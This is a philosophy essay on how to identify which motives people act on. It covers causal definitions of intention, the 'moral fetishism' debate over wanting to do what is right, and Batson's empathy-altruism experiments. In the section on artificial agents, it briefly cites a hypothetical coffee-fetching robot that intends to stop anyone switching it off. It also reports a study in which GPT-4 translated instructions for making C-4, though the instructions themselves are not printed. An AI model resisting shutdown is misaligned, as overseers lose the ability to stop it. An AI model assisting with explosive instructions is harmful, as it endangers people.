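Dietrich and List criticise the behaviourists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended a "mindless economics" in 2008. As they describe this position, economists should test theories only against people's choices, and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. A behaviourist can still distinguish the Ana who cares about her promise from the one who cares about the money, since they would choose different days if the solicitor were coming on Sunday. But if two accounts of her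 motives implied the same choice in every possible situation, the behaviourist would count them as one theory.

Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. A science also doesn't have to stick to one kind of evidence. Physicists found ways to detect particles that had once been purely theoretical, and economists could use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains.

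This is a good reply to the claim that motives can't be real because we see only choices, but it doesn't tell us what kind of fact a motive is. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural approaches. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, for example what causes it and what it leads to. According to the paper, their hypotheses are about how people are disposed to respond to different inputs. On that view, "Ana cares about the money" describes how she would respond if, for instance, the will changed.

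A mentalist could accept this if the responses include more than choices. Ana's motives also affect what she notices, what she checks and what disappoints her. But dispositions to choose would not be enough by themselves. The man who likes walking to work, and thinks of the bus fare only when it rains, is disposed to walk to save the fare. On a dry morning he still has that disposition, but he is walking because he likes it, not to save the fare.

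### What if it were going to happen anyway?

Dietrich and List start with the properties an agent cares about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start with the outcomes of an agent's actions. They want a definition of intention that applies to artificial agents as well as people. In their first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

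In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

Suppose Ana values her uncle's comfort at 5, keeping her word at 4 and her free afternoon at 7, and she is certain that a visit would both comfort her uncle and keep her word. Visiting is worth 9 and staying at home is worth 7, so she goes. If her uncle were going to be comfortable anyway, staying at home would be worth 7 + 5 = 12, and she would stay there. If her word were going to be kept anyway, staying at home would be worth 7 + 4 = 11, and she would again stay. She therefore intends both outcomes. If her visit also wakes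 the man in the next bed, she does not intend that, because staying at home would be no better if he were going to wake up anyway.

The definition is also correct in the case where Ana is ashamed of thinking about the money and visits to be a better niece. She would still go if her inheritance were safe, so protecting it is not her purpose in going.

### The formal definition

The full definition uses a causal model, which represents what the agent believes about how her decision affects other things and how those affect her utility. A *policy* is a rule for what to do given what she knows. A *setting* fixes everything in the model that is left to chance. Suppose she follows policy π. She intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in a particular setting if:

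1. O is all or part of a set of outcomes Y, and for each outcome in Y there is a set of settings in which we hold it fixed. The setting she is in must be among them for every outcome in O.
2. There is another policy π′ she could have followed for which E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y held fixed]. Here E[U] is her expected utility, and "held fixed" means that the outcomes in Y are what they would have been under π, in the settings chosen for them.
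3. We can't remove any outcome from Y, or any setting from those chosen for it, without making condition 2 false.

The settings matter because an outcome may come about whatever the agent does. Suppose an old friend might unexpectedly spend Saturday afternoon with Ana's uncle, who would then be comfortable whether or not she came. If the friend does turn up, then by this definition Ana does not intentionally cause her uncle's comfort, even though she went to the hospital for the sake of it. So the definition identifies which outcomes an agent brought about intentionally, but not always which motives were operative.

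Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision must be an actual cause of any outcome she intentionally causes, according to her own model of the world. They present this as an improvement on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which allowed an agent to intend something she believed she could not influence. The result also applies to Donny, who bowls a strike because it would be a sign that his million dollars is already in the post. He may want the strike because of the money, but he does not intend to cause the money to arrive.

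The definition is harder to apply to realizer motives, because it fits best when an action causes the outcome rather than being an instance of it. We can easily imagine Ana's uncle being comfortable without a visit from her, but she can't keep a promise to visit him while staying at home. We could suppose instead that he has released her from the promise. This gives the same arithmetic, but it removes her reason to go without guaranteeing that she keeps her word.

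### Two sufficient motives

The first version of the definition fails when an agent has more reasons than she needs. Suppose Ana's free afternoon is worth only 2, so either her uncle's comfort or her promise alone would be enough to make her visit. Visiting is still worth 9. The table shows what staying at home would be worth if some of the outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed anyway | Value of staying at home | Would she still visit? |
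|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | yes |
| Comfort | 7 | yes |
| Word kept | 6 | yes |
| Comfort and word kept | 11 | no |

Guaranteeing only one outcome does not make staying at home as good as visiting, so under the first version she intends neither. The full definition lets us guarantee both at once. Since neither is enough alone, both belong to the smallest set that removes her reason to visit, and she intends both. She still doesn't intend to wake the man in the next bed, because we could drop that outcome from the set without changing the result.

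Ward and colleagues introduce this refinement with the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would not donate for any one of these benefits alone, and she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she does not intend that.

The definition therefore avoids the absurd result that Ana goes to the hospital for no reason. But it selects the same motives as the test for minimal sufficient sets at every value of the afternoon considered there. So it has the same odd result that the money is no longer selected when her afternoon is worth 8.5 but is selected again when it is worth 10.

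It also has trouble with a motive that Ana has but doesn't act on. Suppose that protecting her inheritance is worth 3 to her and her afternoon is worth 2. If we include the money in her utility, visiting is worth 12, and we have to guarantee all three outcomes before staying at home is as good. On this account, she then intends to protect her inheritance. If she wants the money but isn't visiting to protect it, we can get the right answer only by leaving it out of her utility, which requires already knowing that she isn't acting on it.

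Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which we fix some outcomes and see whether the agent changes what she does. This version does not require us to know her utility. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for her however we change the situation, and chooses her original policy over the alternative only when it is strictly better.

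Suppose the friend is certain to be with Ana's uncle all day and her uncle has released her from her promise. If she still gives up her afternoon, the money could explain why. If she stays at home, the money probably wasn't motivating her before. Her choice is useful evidence only if the afternoon is worth less to her than the money. If it were worth 4, she would stay at home whether or not the money motivated her. And even if she gives up her afternoon, she might, like the man who remembers his bus fare in the rain, have started to act on the money only when her other motives were gone.

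### Means and ends in a causal model

An advantage of causal models is that they can represent a chain of motives. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. To do so, it must get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway. In the same sense, Ana intends to catch the bus.

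Intending an outcome is therefore not the same as wanting it for itself. In the model, the difference is whether Ana's utility depends directly on the outcome. If she cares about her uncle for his own sake, her utility depends directly on his comfort. If she wants him to be comfortable only so that he won't change his will, his comfort affects her utility only through the inheritance. In the second case, she would no longer care about his comfort if the inheritance were certain. Unlike a list of salient properties, the model can therefore represent her motivational structure.

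### Artificial agents

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. This agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

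They admit that they could not check every set of outcomes, which the definition requires, but say the first result at least shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Even this does not follow, because the agent could have two sufficient motives, as Ana did. If it wanted both to get the coin and to reach the end of the level, and either would have been enough to make it run there, it would keep running after we gave it the coin.

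They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by changing its prompts. In one test, a person with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the person to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, provided the person was not allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the person to seek help. In another test, they told it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple.

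The result was less clear when Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. If we apply the definition mechanically, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make an explosive, since it stopped helping once the user already knew. The researchers suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. The researchers added the sentence to hold one outcome fixed, the user knowing how to make C-4, but it may also have changed what GPT-4 believed or what it was trying to do.

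## A test case: wanting to do what is right

Ana may have another motive for visiting her uncle. She thinks that visiting him is right, and she wants to do what is right. Since the 1990s, philosophers have disagreed about whether this motive is admirable or cold. The main objection is that people with this motive care about their friends and relatives only because they think they morally should.

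### De re and de dicto

"Ana wants to do what is right" can be true in two ways. On the *de re* reading, Ana wants to do acts that are in fact right. If she wants to keep her word, and keeping it is right, then she wants to do what is right, even if she never thinks of it as right. On the *de dicto* reading, she wants to do whatever is right, and she thinks of what she wants in those terms.

Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, borrows an example from Jamie Dreier about a woman called Kalista. Kalista can want, de dicto, to do what is right without having any idea what the right thing is, or while having the wrong idea. If she thought it right to beat up homeless people, she would want to beat them up.

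The distinction concerns how a person thinks of what she wants. Whether her motive is intrinsic or derived depends on what she wants that thing for, so on each reading the motive can be intrinsic, instrumental or realizer.

| | De re | De dicto |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Ana wants to keep her word, for its own sake | Ana wants to do what is right, for its own sake |
| Instrumental | Ana wants to visit so that her uncle won't change his will | Ana wants to do what is right so that people will think well of her |
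| Realizer | Ana wants to visit because a visit would keep her word | Ana wants to do what is right because that would be obeying God |

An intrinsic desire to do what is right can also produce other motives. If Ana has that desire and believes a visit would be right, she has a realizer motive for the visit, since the visit would be an instance of doing right.

### Smith's argument

Michael Smith made the desire to do what is right controversial in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he used it to attack the view called externalism. The dispute begins with the observation that people who come to think they ought to do something usually acquire some motivation to do it. Other beliefs don't usually motivate people on their own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, someone can judge that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection without being moved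 to take it, unless they also want to be cured or think they ought to treat the infection.

Internalists hold that moral judgements motivate by themselves, at least in suitable conditions. Externalists hold that a person could sincerely make such a judgement and feel no motivation. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) thinks both sides can tell persuasive stories. Smith, thirty years after his own book, still takes the central problem of metaethics (the study of what morality is) to be how moral judgements can be both objective and necessarily connected with motivation if Hume was right about what motivates us.

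Suppose Ana has a great-aunt whom she finds tiresome, and has always thought she owed her nothing. A friend persuades her that she ought to visit the old woman now and then. If Ana is a good person and not weak-willed, we would expect her to be at least somewhat motivated to go. Smith's argument is about where this new motivation comes from:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motives reliably change to match.
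2. If externalism is true, the new judgement does not produce the new motive by itself, so the motive must come from some desire she already had.
3. The only desire that would reliably follow her judgements, wherever they led, is a desire to do what is right, de dicto.
4. So if externalism is true, this desire is what makes her a good person, and she cares about honesty, her friends and her children only because she thinks it right to.
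5. But good people care about these things non-derivatively, and caring only about doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So externalism is false.

Smith compares the good person to a good lover, who has a direct concern for the person they love. He also borrows the phrase "one thought too many" from Bernard Williams. Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife, and said the man has one thought too many if he thinks "it's my wife, and in situations like this morality permits me to save my wife".

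### What kind of derivation does each premise assume?

Premise 1, that motives follow judgements, means only that when Ana's opinion about her great-aunt changes, her motivation changes too. It does not assume that the new motive is derived from another one. Internalists and externalists can both accept it.

Premise 2 assumes that for an externalist the new motive must be derived, but it doesn't specify the kind of derivation. Smith's alternative is that the judgement gives a rational person a direct concern for her great-aunt, not derived from any earlier desire.

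The derivation in premise 3 must be of the realizer kind, because Ana now thinks that visiting her great-aunt would itself be doing right. This is easy to miss because Smith calls desires that result from intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs "instrumental", a word that suggests tools.

Premise 4 depends on a much stronger assumption, that the good person's concerns are *merely* derived. The earlier premises do not support this, because they concern a motive that Ana acquired when she changed her mind, and she did not come to love her uncle that way. David Copp pointed out that a good person could want to do what is right de dicto and also directly want good things for her loved ones. Externalists can say that the de dicto desire explains why Ana's motives change with her opinions without saying that it explains all her motives.

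Smith's premise 5, that good people care non-derivatively, rules out caring about a friend merely as a means or merely as an instance of something. But the premise gets some of its appeal from the thought of people who treat their friends as a means, for example to a clear conscience. So we should ask whether it is as plausible when the motive is a realizer.

### Helping a friend because it is right

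Suppose Ana spends a morning helping a friend move house, and she wants to help him as an instance of doing right rather than as a means to an end. If she only wanted a clear conscience, she could take a pill that removed guilt instead of helping. The pill wouldn't satisfy a desire to do right, because her friend would still have to move without her help.

This answers part of Smith's complaint, but he could restate it. If Ana wants to help *merely* as an instance of doing right, her motivation depends entirely on her belief that helping is right. If someone persuaded her that she ought to spend the morning raising money for famine relief, she would lose all desire to help her friend and feel no regret. If helping him and helping a stranger were equally right, she would have no preference between them. Her friend could reasonably be hurt to learn either fact, even though she had never treated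 him as a tool.

The better answer is that people can want the same thing both for itself and as an instance of something else. Suppose that Ana's affection for her friend motivates her to help him with a strength of 5, and her desire to do what is right adds 3. If she became convinced that she had no duty to help, she would still have the motivation of 5 from her affection. On the picture Smith attributes to externalists, she would have no motivation left to help him.

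The distinction between instances and means therefore shows that the derived motive is less objectionable than the word "derivative" may suggest, but it doesn't defeat Smith's argument by itself. The argument fails because a person can have both a derived and an intrinsic motive to help a friend, so premise 4 does not follow. Smith could still object to the motives people have just after they change their minds, since Ana may at first want to visit her great-aunt *only* because it is right, but we would have to decide whether that is a fault.

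Smith treats it as common sense that the de dicto motive is bad. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, gives an argument for this. Tallness measures height but has no height of its own. Similarly, the rightness of an act may simply measure how strongly moral reasons support it. If so, someone who wants rightness itself wants the measure, when it is the things measured that deserve her concern. This is a good reason not to let concern for rightness replace concern for people's comfort or for keeping promises. But someone who cares about both comfort and promises may also want to weigh them correctly when they conflict, and that desire does not seem misguided.

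### When the de dicto motive is useful

Carbonell argues that good people sometimes need the desire to do what is right. She starts with Williams's husband, whose concern for his wife may be enough to get him into the water. He may add the thought about morality only because he is scrupulous. His wife wants him to care about her non-derivatively, but she may not want him to act on that care without thinking. If he had to drive his boat through twenty swimming children to reach her, he ought to ask whether he may do so. The husband also hasn't changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from his case about people who have.

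Carbonell describes four roles that the de dicto motive can play. The last column of the table places each role in the agent's motivational structure, though Carbonell does not make these placements herself.

| Job | Example | The desire to do what is right |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order reasoning | A man checks whether he may save his wife before a stranger | tests a motive he already has, and may not be one he acts on |
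| Governance | A mother wants to save her daughter from a cheetah and also not to harm the cheetah | helps her choose between two direct motives |
| Impetus | A driver decides it is wrong to drive while very tired, but still feels like driving | gives him a realizer motive for staying off the road |
| Stopgap | A voter doesn't know whether raising the minimum wage would be right | gives her an instrumental motive for finding out |

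The desire to do what is right may only limit what the agent does in the first two cases, as Herman thought duty could, but it is the operative intrinsic motivation in the last two. The voter's motivational structure changes as she learns more. While she is still deciding, she wants to read what economists have written as a means of finding out which vote is right. Once she has made up her mind, she wants to cast that vote as an instance of doing right.

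Carbonell adds that when the desire to do right conflicts with what we otherwise feel like doing, we can be sure we are acting on moral reasons. This goes too far, because the tired driver might have stayed at home out of fear of crashing or of the police.

Strong commitments make the driver's problem worse. Carbonell imagines a painter who concludes that morality requires him to give up his art. After years of forming habits and feelings around it, he can't drop it at will, and she thinks it would be suspicious if he could. He may have to rely on his desire to do what is right until his other motives change to match. Hallvard Lillehammer gives a more ordinary example. A woman who is tired of her husband, and for the moment indifferent to his feelings, wants to have an affair. She decides against it only because it would be wrong. Her husband would probably prefer that she had another reason,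 but it would be strange to call this one a fetish.

The motive may also change later. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued that a desire derived from another can come to work independently of it. At first, Ana may visit her great-aunt only because she ought to, but a year later she may go because she likes hearing about the war. Carbonell thinks that the morally best people must make this change with the things they are committed to. If Ana were still visiting purely from duty after ten years, Smith's description would begin to fit her.

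### Acting when unsure what is right

Carbonell's voter can find out more before she votes, but people often have to act while they are still unsure what is right. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) uses Smith's charge of fetishism to argue that they need not avoid the risk of acting wrongly. His main examples are Carla and Martha. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha prefers steak to tofu. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that it is permissible, but she is not certain.

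Weatherson thinks that Carla would be wrong to use the bottle and that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. Carla would be risking the lives of people she knows to be valuable. Martha knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only about its moral importance. In the example, she does not value the cow's interests above her dinner and is not required to. So, he says, she could turn down the steak as a precaution only out of a concern for morality as such.

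He compares her to Bruce, who is choosing between an art gallery and an evening of video games with friends. Bruce knows he would enjoy the games more, and is almost sure they would do him more good. But he thinks there is a small chance that art provides a "higher" pleasure that counts for more. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for Bruce to go to the gallery for that reason, because he would have to want his own welfare, whatever that turned out to be, instead of health, happiness and friendship.

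Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that Martha could have any of three kinds of motive for refusing the steak:

- She could be moved by the features that might matter morally, such as the suffering of the cow.
- She could be moved by a "thick" moral consideration, which describes an act as well as judging it. For example, she might want not to wrong the cow severely.
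- She could be moved by rightness, or by moral reasons, as such.

Sepielli asks what an agent is "ultimately motivated" by. This is close to asking for her operative intrinsic motivation, since an ultimate motive does not derive from another and the agent is acting on it. But he does not use the word "operative" or divide motives into intrinsic, instrumental and realizer. His three kinds of motivation differ in what the agent cares about, and Weatherson's charge requires motivation of the third kind.

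Weatherson claims that Martha doesn't value the cow's interests. Sepielli answers that valuing comes in degrees. Someone may drive to a shop without believing that it is open, if they think there is a fair chance that it is. Similarly, someone with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters may have some concern for the suffering itself, though less than if she were certain. If we asked Martha why she was having tofu, she would probably say that eating the cow might turn out to be very wrong. Sepielli thinks this is because "for the cow's sake" would imply that she was sure the cow mattered. As with other explanations of choices, she may have been moved by something she doesn't mention, in this case concern for the cow.

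Martha's uncertainty could give her a motive of strength 2 to refuse the steak in two ways. She could have a desire of strength 8 to avoid doing wrong, and think there is a 0.25 chance that eating steak is wrong. Her motive to refuse would then be a realizer motive, weakened by her doubt about whether eating steak is an instance of wrongdoing. Or she could have an intrinsic concern of strength 2 for the cow, which would be stronger if she were surer that cows mattered. She would make the same choice either way, so Weatherson cannot infer from it that she cares about morality as such.

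Sepielli's account of the second structure requires that a belief can directly strengthen an intrinsic desire. An internalist such as Smith can easily accept that. In later work, Smith made the force of a moral judgement depend on how important the matter seems and how confident the person is. An externalist would have to explain why Martha's concern for the cow strengthens and weakens with her opinions, and might end up citing a desire to do what is right after all.

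Weatherson accepts that being motivated by thick considerations is not fetishistic, but thinks they support only a weak case for caution, because the risk of showing a small vice is easy to outweigh. Sepielli objects that this treats all thick considerations as if they were about virtues and vices. The risk of severely wronging someone is much harder to outweigh than the risk of being a little cowardly.

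Sepielli also argues that even if Martha were moved by rightness as such, she could still be moved directly by people's welfare whenever she was confident that it mattered. Finally, he doubts that a bad motive could show that her caution was mistaken. We wouldn't advise someone against an otherwise sensible act because she would do it from a bad motive. This last reply is the most damaging to Weatherson because he wants a conclusion about what Martha ought to do, and the charge of fetishism, even if fair, would be about how much credit she deserves.

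### How much does the agent care about morality?

People who are unsure what is right also differ in how much they care about it. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, criticises a popular theory that leaves this out. On that theory, an agent should score each option according to each moral view, weight the scores by how likely she thinks each view is, and choose the option with the highest total. In Makins's example, a lottery winner can give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view on which the charity scores 1,000 and her family 10, and 0.6 in a view on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60.

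charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424

family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

Under the theory, she should give to the charity, although she thinks the view that favours her family is more likely to be true. One objection is that a view that assigns enormous scores can determine her choice even if she thinks it very unlikely. Another is that different views' scores may have no common scale. Some views, such as the Ten Commandments, assign no scores.

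Makins thinks these problems arise because the scores come from the moral views when they should come from the agent. He proposes asking how much she would desire each option *on the supposition* that a given view is true:

expected desirability of an option = sum over all views of (desirability of the option, supposing the view is true × credence in the view)

Suppose that the lottery winner, imagining that the impartial view is true, would desire giving to the charity with strength 50 and giving to her family with strength 30. Imagining that the other view is true, she would desire them with strengths 10 and 60. The totals are 26 for the charity and 48 for her family, so she gives the money to her family. She can take morality seriously and still care about other things. Makins argues that this is not irrational, though others may criticise her morally for it.

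He does not discuss whether wanting to do right as such is a fetish, but his proposal bears on the question. The winner's 60 for her family might come from love, from a wish to do what is right, or from both, and the calculation is the same. So a person can take moral uncertainty into account without having any particular motivational structure. As with Dietrich and List's rankings, we could not tell from the numbers which of her motives were operative.

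### Lerner's puzzle

Lerner thinks that many people want to do what is right as such and for its own sake, and that this can be rational. He imagines Delilah, who owns a factory farm and knows everything that goes on there. She also knows how factory farms affect the environment, the economy and the pleasure people take in their food. She has no settled view about whether running one is wrong, so she puts time and effort into working it out.

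Lerner asks what she could want. If she only wanted to do the right thing under some non-moral description, such as "whatever causes the least suffering", she would already know which act that was and wouldn't need to deliberate. So she must want to do what is right under the description "what is right". If she doesn't want this as a means to anything else, the motive is intrinsic, and her inquiry is the means of satisfying it.

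Weatherson thinks instead that people who deliberate about what is right are usually trying to reconcile the things they value. Delilah may care about her animals, her workers and cheap food, and want to know how to fit these concerns together. Sepielli wonders why this aim should be any less fetishistic, since it also seems a long way from concern for anyone's welfare.

Another of Lerner's examples is harder for Weatherson to explain. Painfree has never felt pain and wonders whether it would be right to torture puppies for fun. A moral expert he has good reason to trust tells him that the answer depends on what a certain experience is like, but is run over by a bus before explaining how. Painfree then accepts a sadist's offer to show him what pain feels like. He can't be trying to reconcile pain with his other values, because he doesn't yet know enough about it to value or disvalue it. The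 story is far-fetched, but people do ask war veterans and recovering addicts about experiences they cannot imagine, to learn how they ought to treat others.

The puzzle is how a desire to do what is right can be rational. Lerner argues that it is not rational to want something for its own sake unless you know its essential nature. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite and knows only that it is salty can rationally want to taste it because they like salty things, but not for its own sake. Their rational desire is a realizer motive, because tasting Vegemite would be a way of tasting something salty.

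He then argues that the standard theories of morality cannot explain how Delilah's desire meets this condition:

- Some naturalists think that rightness is a natural property whose nature we have to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Delilah has not finished her inquiry, so she doesn't yet know what she wants.
- Non-naturalists usually hold that rightness has no effects and that we cannot experience it. It is then hard to see how Delilah could know its nature.
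- Moral functionalists think that we already have a tacit grasp of rightness, which is roughly what we would treat as right after long reflection. Lerner doubts that this is worth caring about for its own sake, and says that caring about it very strongly would itself seem fetishistic.
- Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs about moral properties. On their view, there is no property of rightness for Delilah to want.

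If no theory can do better, Lerner is inclined to conclude that nothing is really right or wrong. It would be more reasonable to doubt his condition. He already exempts people from it, since we can want our mothers to be happy without knowing their essence. Friendship seems to be another exception. Someone may know everything about how they get on with a colleague and still wonder whether it amounts to friendship. It doesn't follow that they are irrational to want friends for their own sake. Lerner might answer that they have a tacit grasp of what friendship is, but then Delilah could have a tacit grasp of what rightness is.

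### A third reading

Howard points out that both sides have overlooked a third way of wanting to do what is right. Linguists have known since Janet Fodor's work that sentences about wanting something can have three readings. In Howard's example, Jules wants a Big Kahuna burger, which is any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. On the de re reading, he has seen a particular burger and wants that one. On the de dicto reading, he has heard of Big Kahuna burgers and wants one, thinking of it as a Big Kahuna. On the *nonspecific* reading, he craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce, but has no particular one in mind and does not think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna.

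A person can want to do what is right in the same way. Suppose for simplicity that acts are right only because they relieve suffering. If Ana wants to do anything that relieves suffering, and wants to do it because it relieves suffering, she wants to do the right kind of act. She need not have a particular act in mind or think of such acts as right.

Howard thinks this reading combines the advantages of the other two. Kant's selfish shopkeeper wants to give honest change, which is right, so he wants to do what is right de re. But he cares only about his reputation, so he does not want to do the right *kind* of act. Someone with the de dicto desire cares about morality but may be wrong about what it requires. Ana's nonspecific desire is for what really is right, and she wants it for the features that make it right, so her desire cannot distract her from those features in the way Smith feared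 the de dicto desire would.

Howard offers this proposal tentatively because it depends on disputed claims about when reports of desires are true. It also becomes more complicated if many features can make an act right. Fairness can, for example, but a fair division of disputed land might have catastrophic results. Ana would then have to be drawn to acts whose right-making features outweigh whatever counts against them, which is a demanding condition for someone who isn't thinking about rightness.

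The nonspecific desire also can't explain everything that the de dicto desire explains. It tracks what is in fact right rather than what Ana thinks is right, so it would not explain why her motives change when her opinions do, particularly if her new opinion is false. It also would not explain why Delilah deliberates.

A speaker at a philosophy conference in July 2026 argued that someone who wants to do an act only insofar as it has a right-making feature is as detached from the act itself as someone who wants to do it because it is right. On this argument, the charge of fetishism applies to both motives or to neither, so philosophers who say that good people are moved by right-making features cannot use the charge against those who favour the de dicto motive.

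The target of this argument is really a kind of realizer motive. If Ana wants to relieve suffering in general, she wants to visit her uncle as an instance of relieving suffering, just as she might want to visit him as an instance of doing right. If that were her only motive, and the man in the next bed were just as lonely, she would be equally willing to sit with that man, and her uncle could reasonably feel that something was missing.

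But he wants Ana to care about *him*, not to be attached to one particular act. If the ward moved visiting hours to the evening, she would have to make a different visit from the one she had planned, and she could make it just as gladly. She can care about him while also wanting to relieve suffering and to do what is right.

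## How far experiments can identify an operative motive

To find out which of two motives someone acted on, psychologists look for a situation in which the motives favour different acts, as Ana's promise and the money did when the solicitor was coming on Sunday. Suppose Ana is upset to find her uncle in pain. She may look for a nurse because she wants his pain to stop, or because she wants her own distress to stop and expects that helping him will stop it. As long as she has to stay at his bedside, both motives favour finding the nurse. If she could go home and soon forget what she had seen, leaving would end her distress but not his pain, so only her concern for him would still favour finding the nurse.

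On the second account, Ana does want her uncle's pain to stop, but only as a means. Egoists explain every kind act this way, and logic alone cannot rule that out. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades trying to test it. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes empathic concern as an "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need". Batson and Shaw expect people to help from selfish motives too.

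### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson and four colleagues published the best-known test in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* The participants in their first experiment were 44 women taking introductory psychology at the University of Kansas. Each believed she was watching another student, Elaine, over closed-circuit television as Elaine tried to do a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine found even the first shocks very unpleasant, and explained that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place. In fact, Elaine was an actress on videotape, and nobody received shocks.

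The researchers varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either much like the participant's own or very different. They varied how easily participants could escape by telling half the women that they would watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, and the other half that they would watch all ten. The table shows how many offered to change places with her.

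| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% (2 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| High empathy | 91% (10 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |

Among women with low empathy, most helped if they had to keep watching otherwise, but few helped if they could leave. People would behave this way if they mainly wanted to stop being upset. Nearly all the women with high empathy helped, whether or not they could leave. When escape was easy, 91 per cent of the high-empathy group helped, compared with 18 per cent of the low-empathy group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about twice in a thousand experiments of this size.

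Groups of 11 are still very small, and similarity may have affected more than empathy. For example, the women might have liked Elaine better when she resembled them. In a second experiment, Batson's group gave 48 women a placebo and told them it had a side effect. Some expected it to make them feel warm and tender, so they attributed any tenderness to the pill and interpreted their remaining reaction to Elaine as distress. Others expected it to make them uneasy, so they interpreted their reaction as sympathy. When escape was easy, 33 per cent of the first group helped, compared with 83 per cent of the second. When escape was difficult, 75 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second helped.

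In-Mind's *Altruism* reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments with this design. They provide good evidence that some people who feel empathic concern have a motive for helping that leaving would not satisfy. But the evidence is about groups. Two of the 11 women with low empathy and easy escape also helped, so we can't tell whether empathy made the difference for any particular woman in the high-empathy group. And when escape was difficult, both motives favoured helping, so a woman who helped may have acted on either or both.

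### Guilt, blame and shared joy

Making escape easy rules out only the motives that leaving would satisfy. If Ana went home while her uncle was in pain, she might feel guilty all evening or worry about what the nurses thought of her. A woman who left while Elaine was still receiving shocks might have expected similar guilt or worry, particularly if Elaine seemed like her.

In 1986, Fultz and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help because they fear blame. They gave participants the chance to help a lonely stranger, and led some to believe that their decision would be anonymous. Empathy was associated with more offers of help whether or not participants thought anyone would know.

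Guilt is harder to remove because people can still feel it after they leave. In 1988, Batson's group gave some participants an excuse not to help by telling them that most people had turned down the same request. Someone who helps to avoid guilt should then find it easier to refuse. Participants with low empathy helped less often when given the excuse, but those with high empathy mostly still helped. The group also asked people to name the colours in which words appeared, a task that takes longer when the meaning of a word is on one's mind. Among participants with high empathy, those who helped were slower with words about the victim's need, but not with words about guilt or praise.

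A person might also help in order to enjoy the other's relief. Batson and colleagues tested this possibility in three experiments, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, they told some participants that they would hear whether the woman they helped had improved, and told others that they would not. Someone helping for this enjoyment should be less inclined to help if they will never hear the good news. In the other two, participants chose whether to receive an update on a needy person after learning that the chance of improvement was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Someone seeking joy should want the update more as good news becomes more likely. None of the experiments produced these predicted results.

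### Relief from sadness

In 1987, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Taking a suffering person's perspective makes people sad as well as sympathetic, and people learn from childhood that helping makes them feel better. They may therefore help in order to cheer themselves up. Leaving the room would not improve their mood, because they would still be sad.

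In one of Cialdini's experiments, some participants unexpectedly received money or praise after seeing someone suffer but before they could help. Those who had taken the victim's perspective still reported strong empathy, but they no longer helped more than other participants. In another experiment, the experimenters gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Among those who believed this, high empathy no longer led to much more helping.

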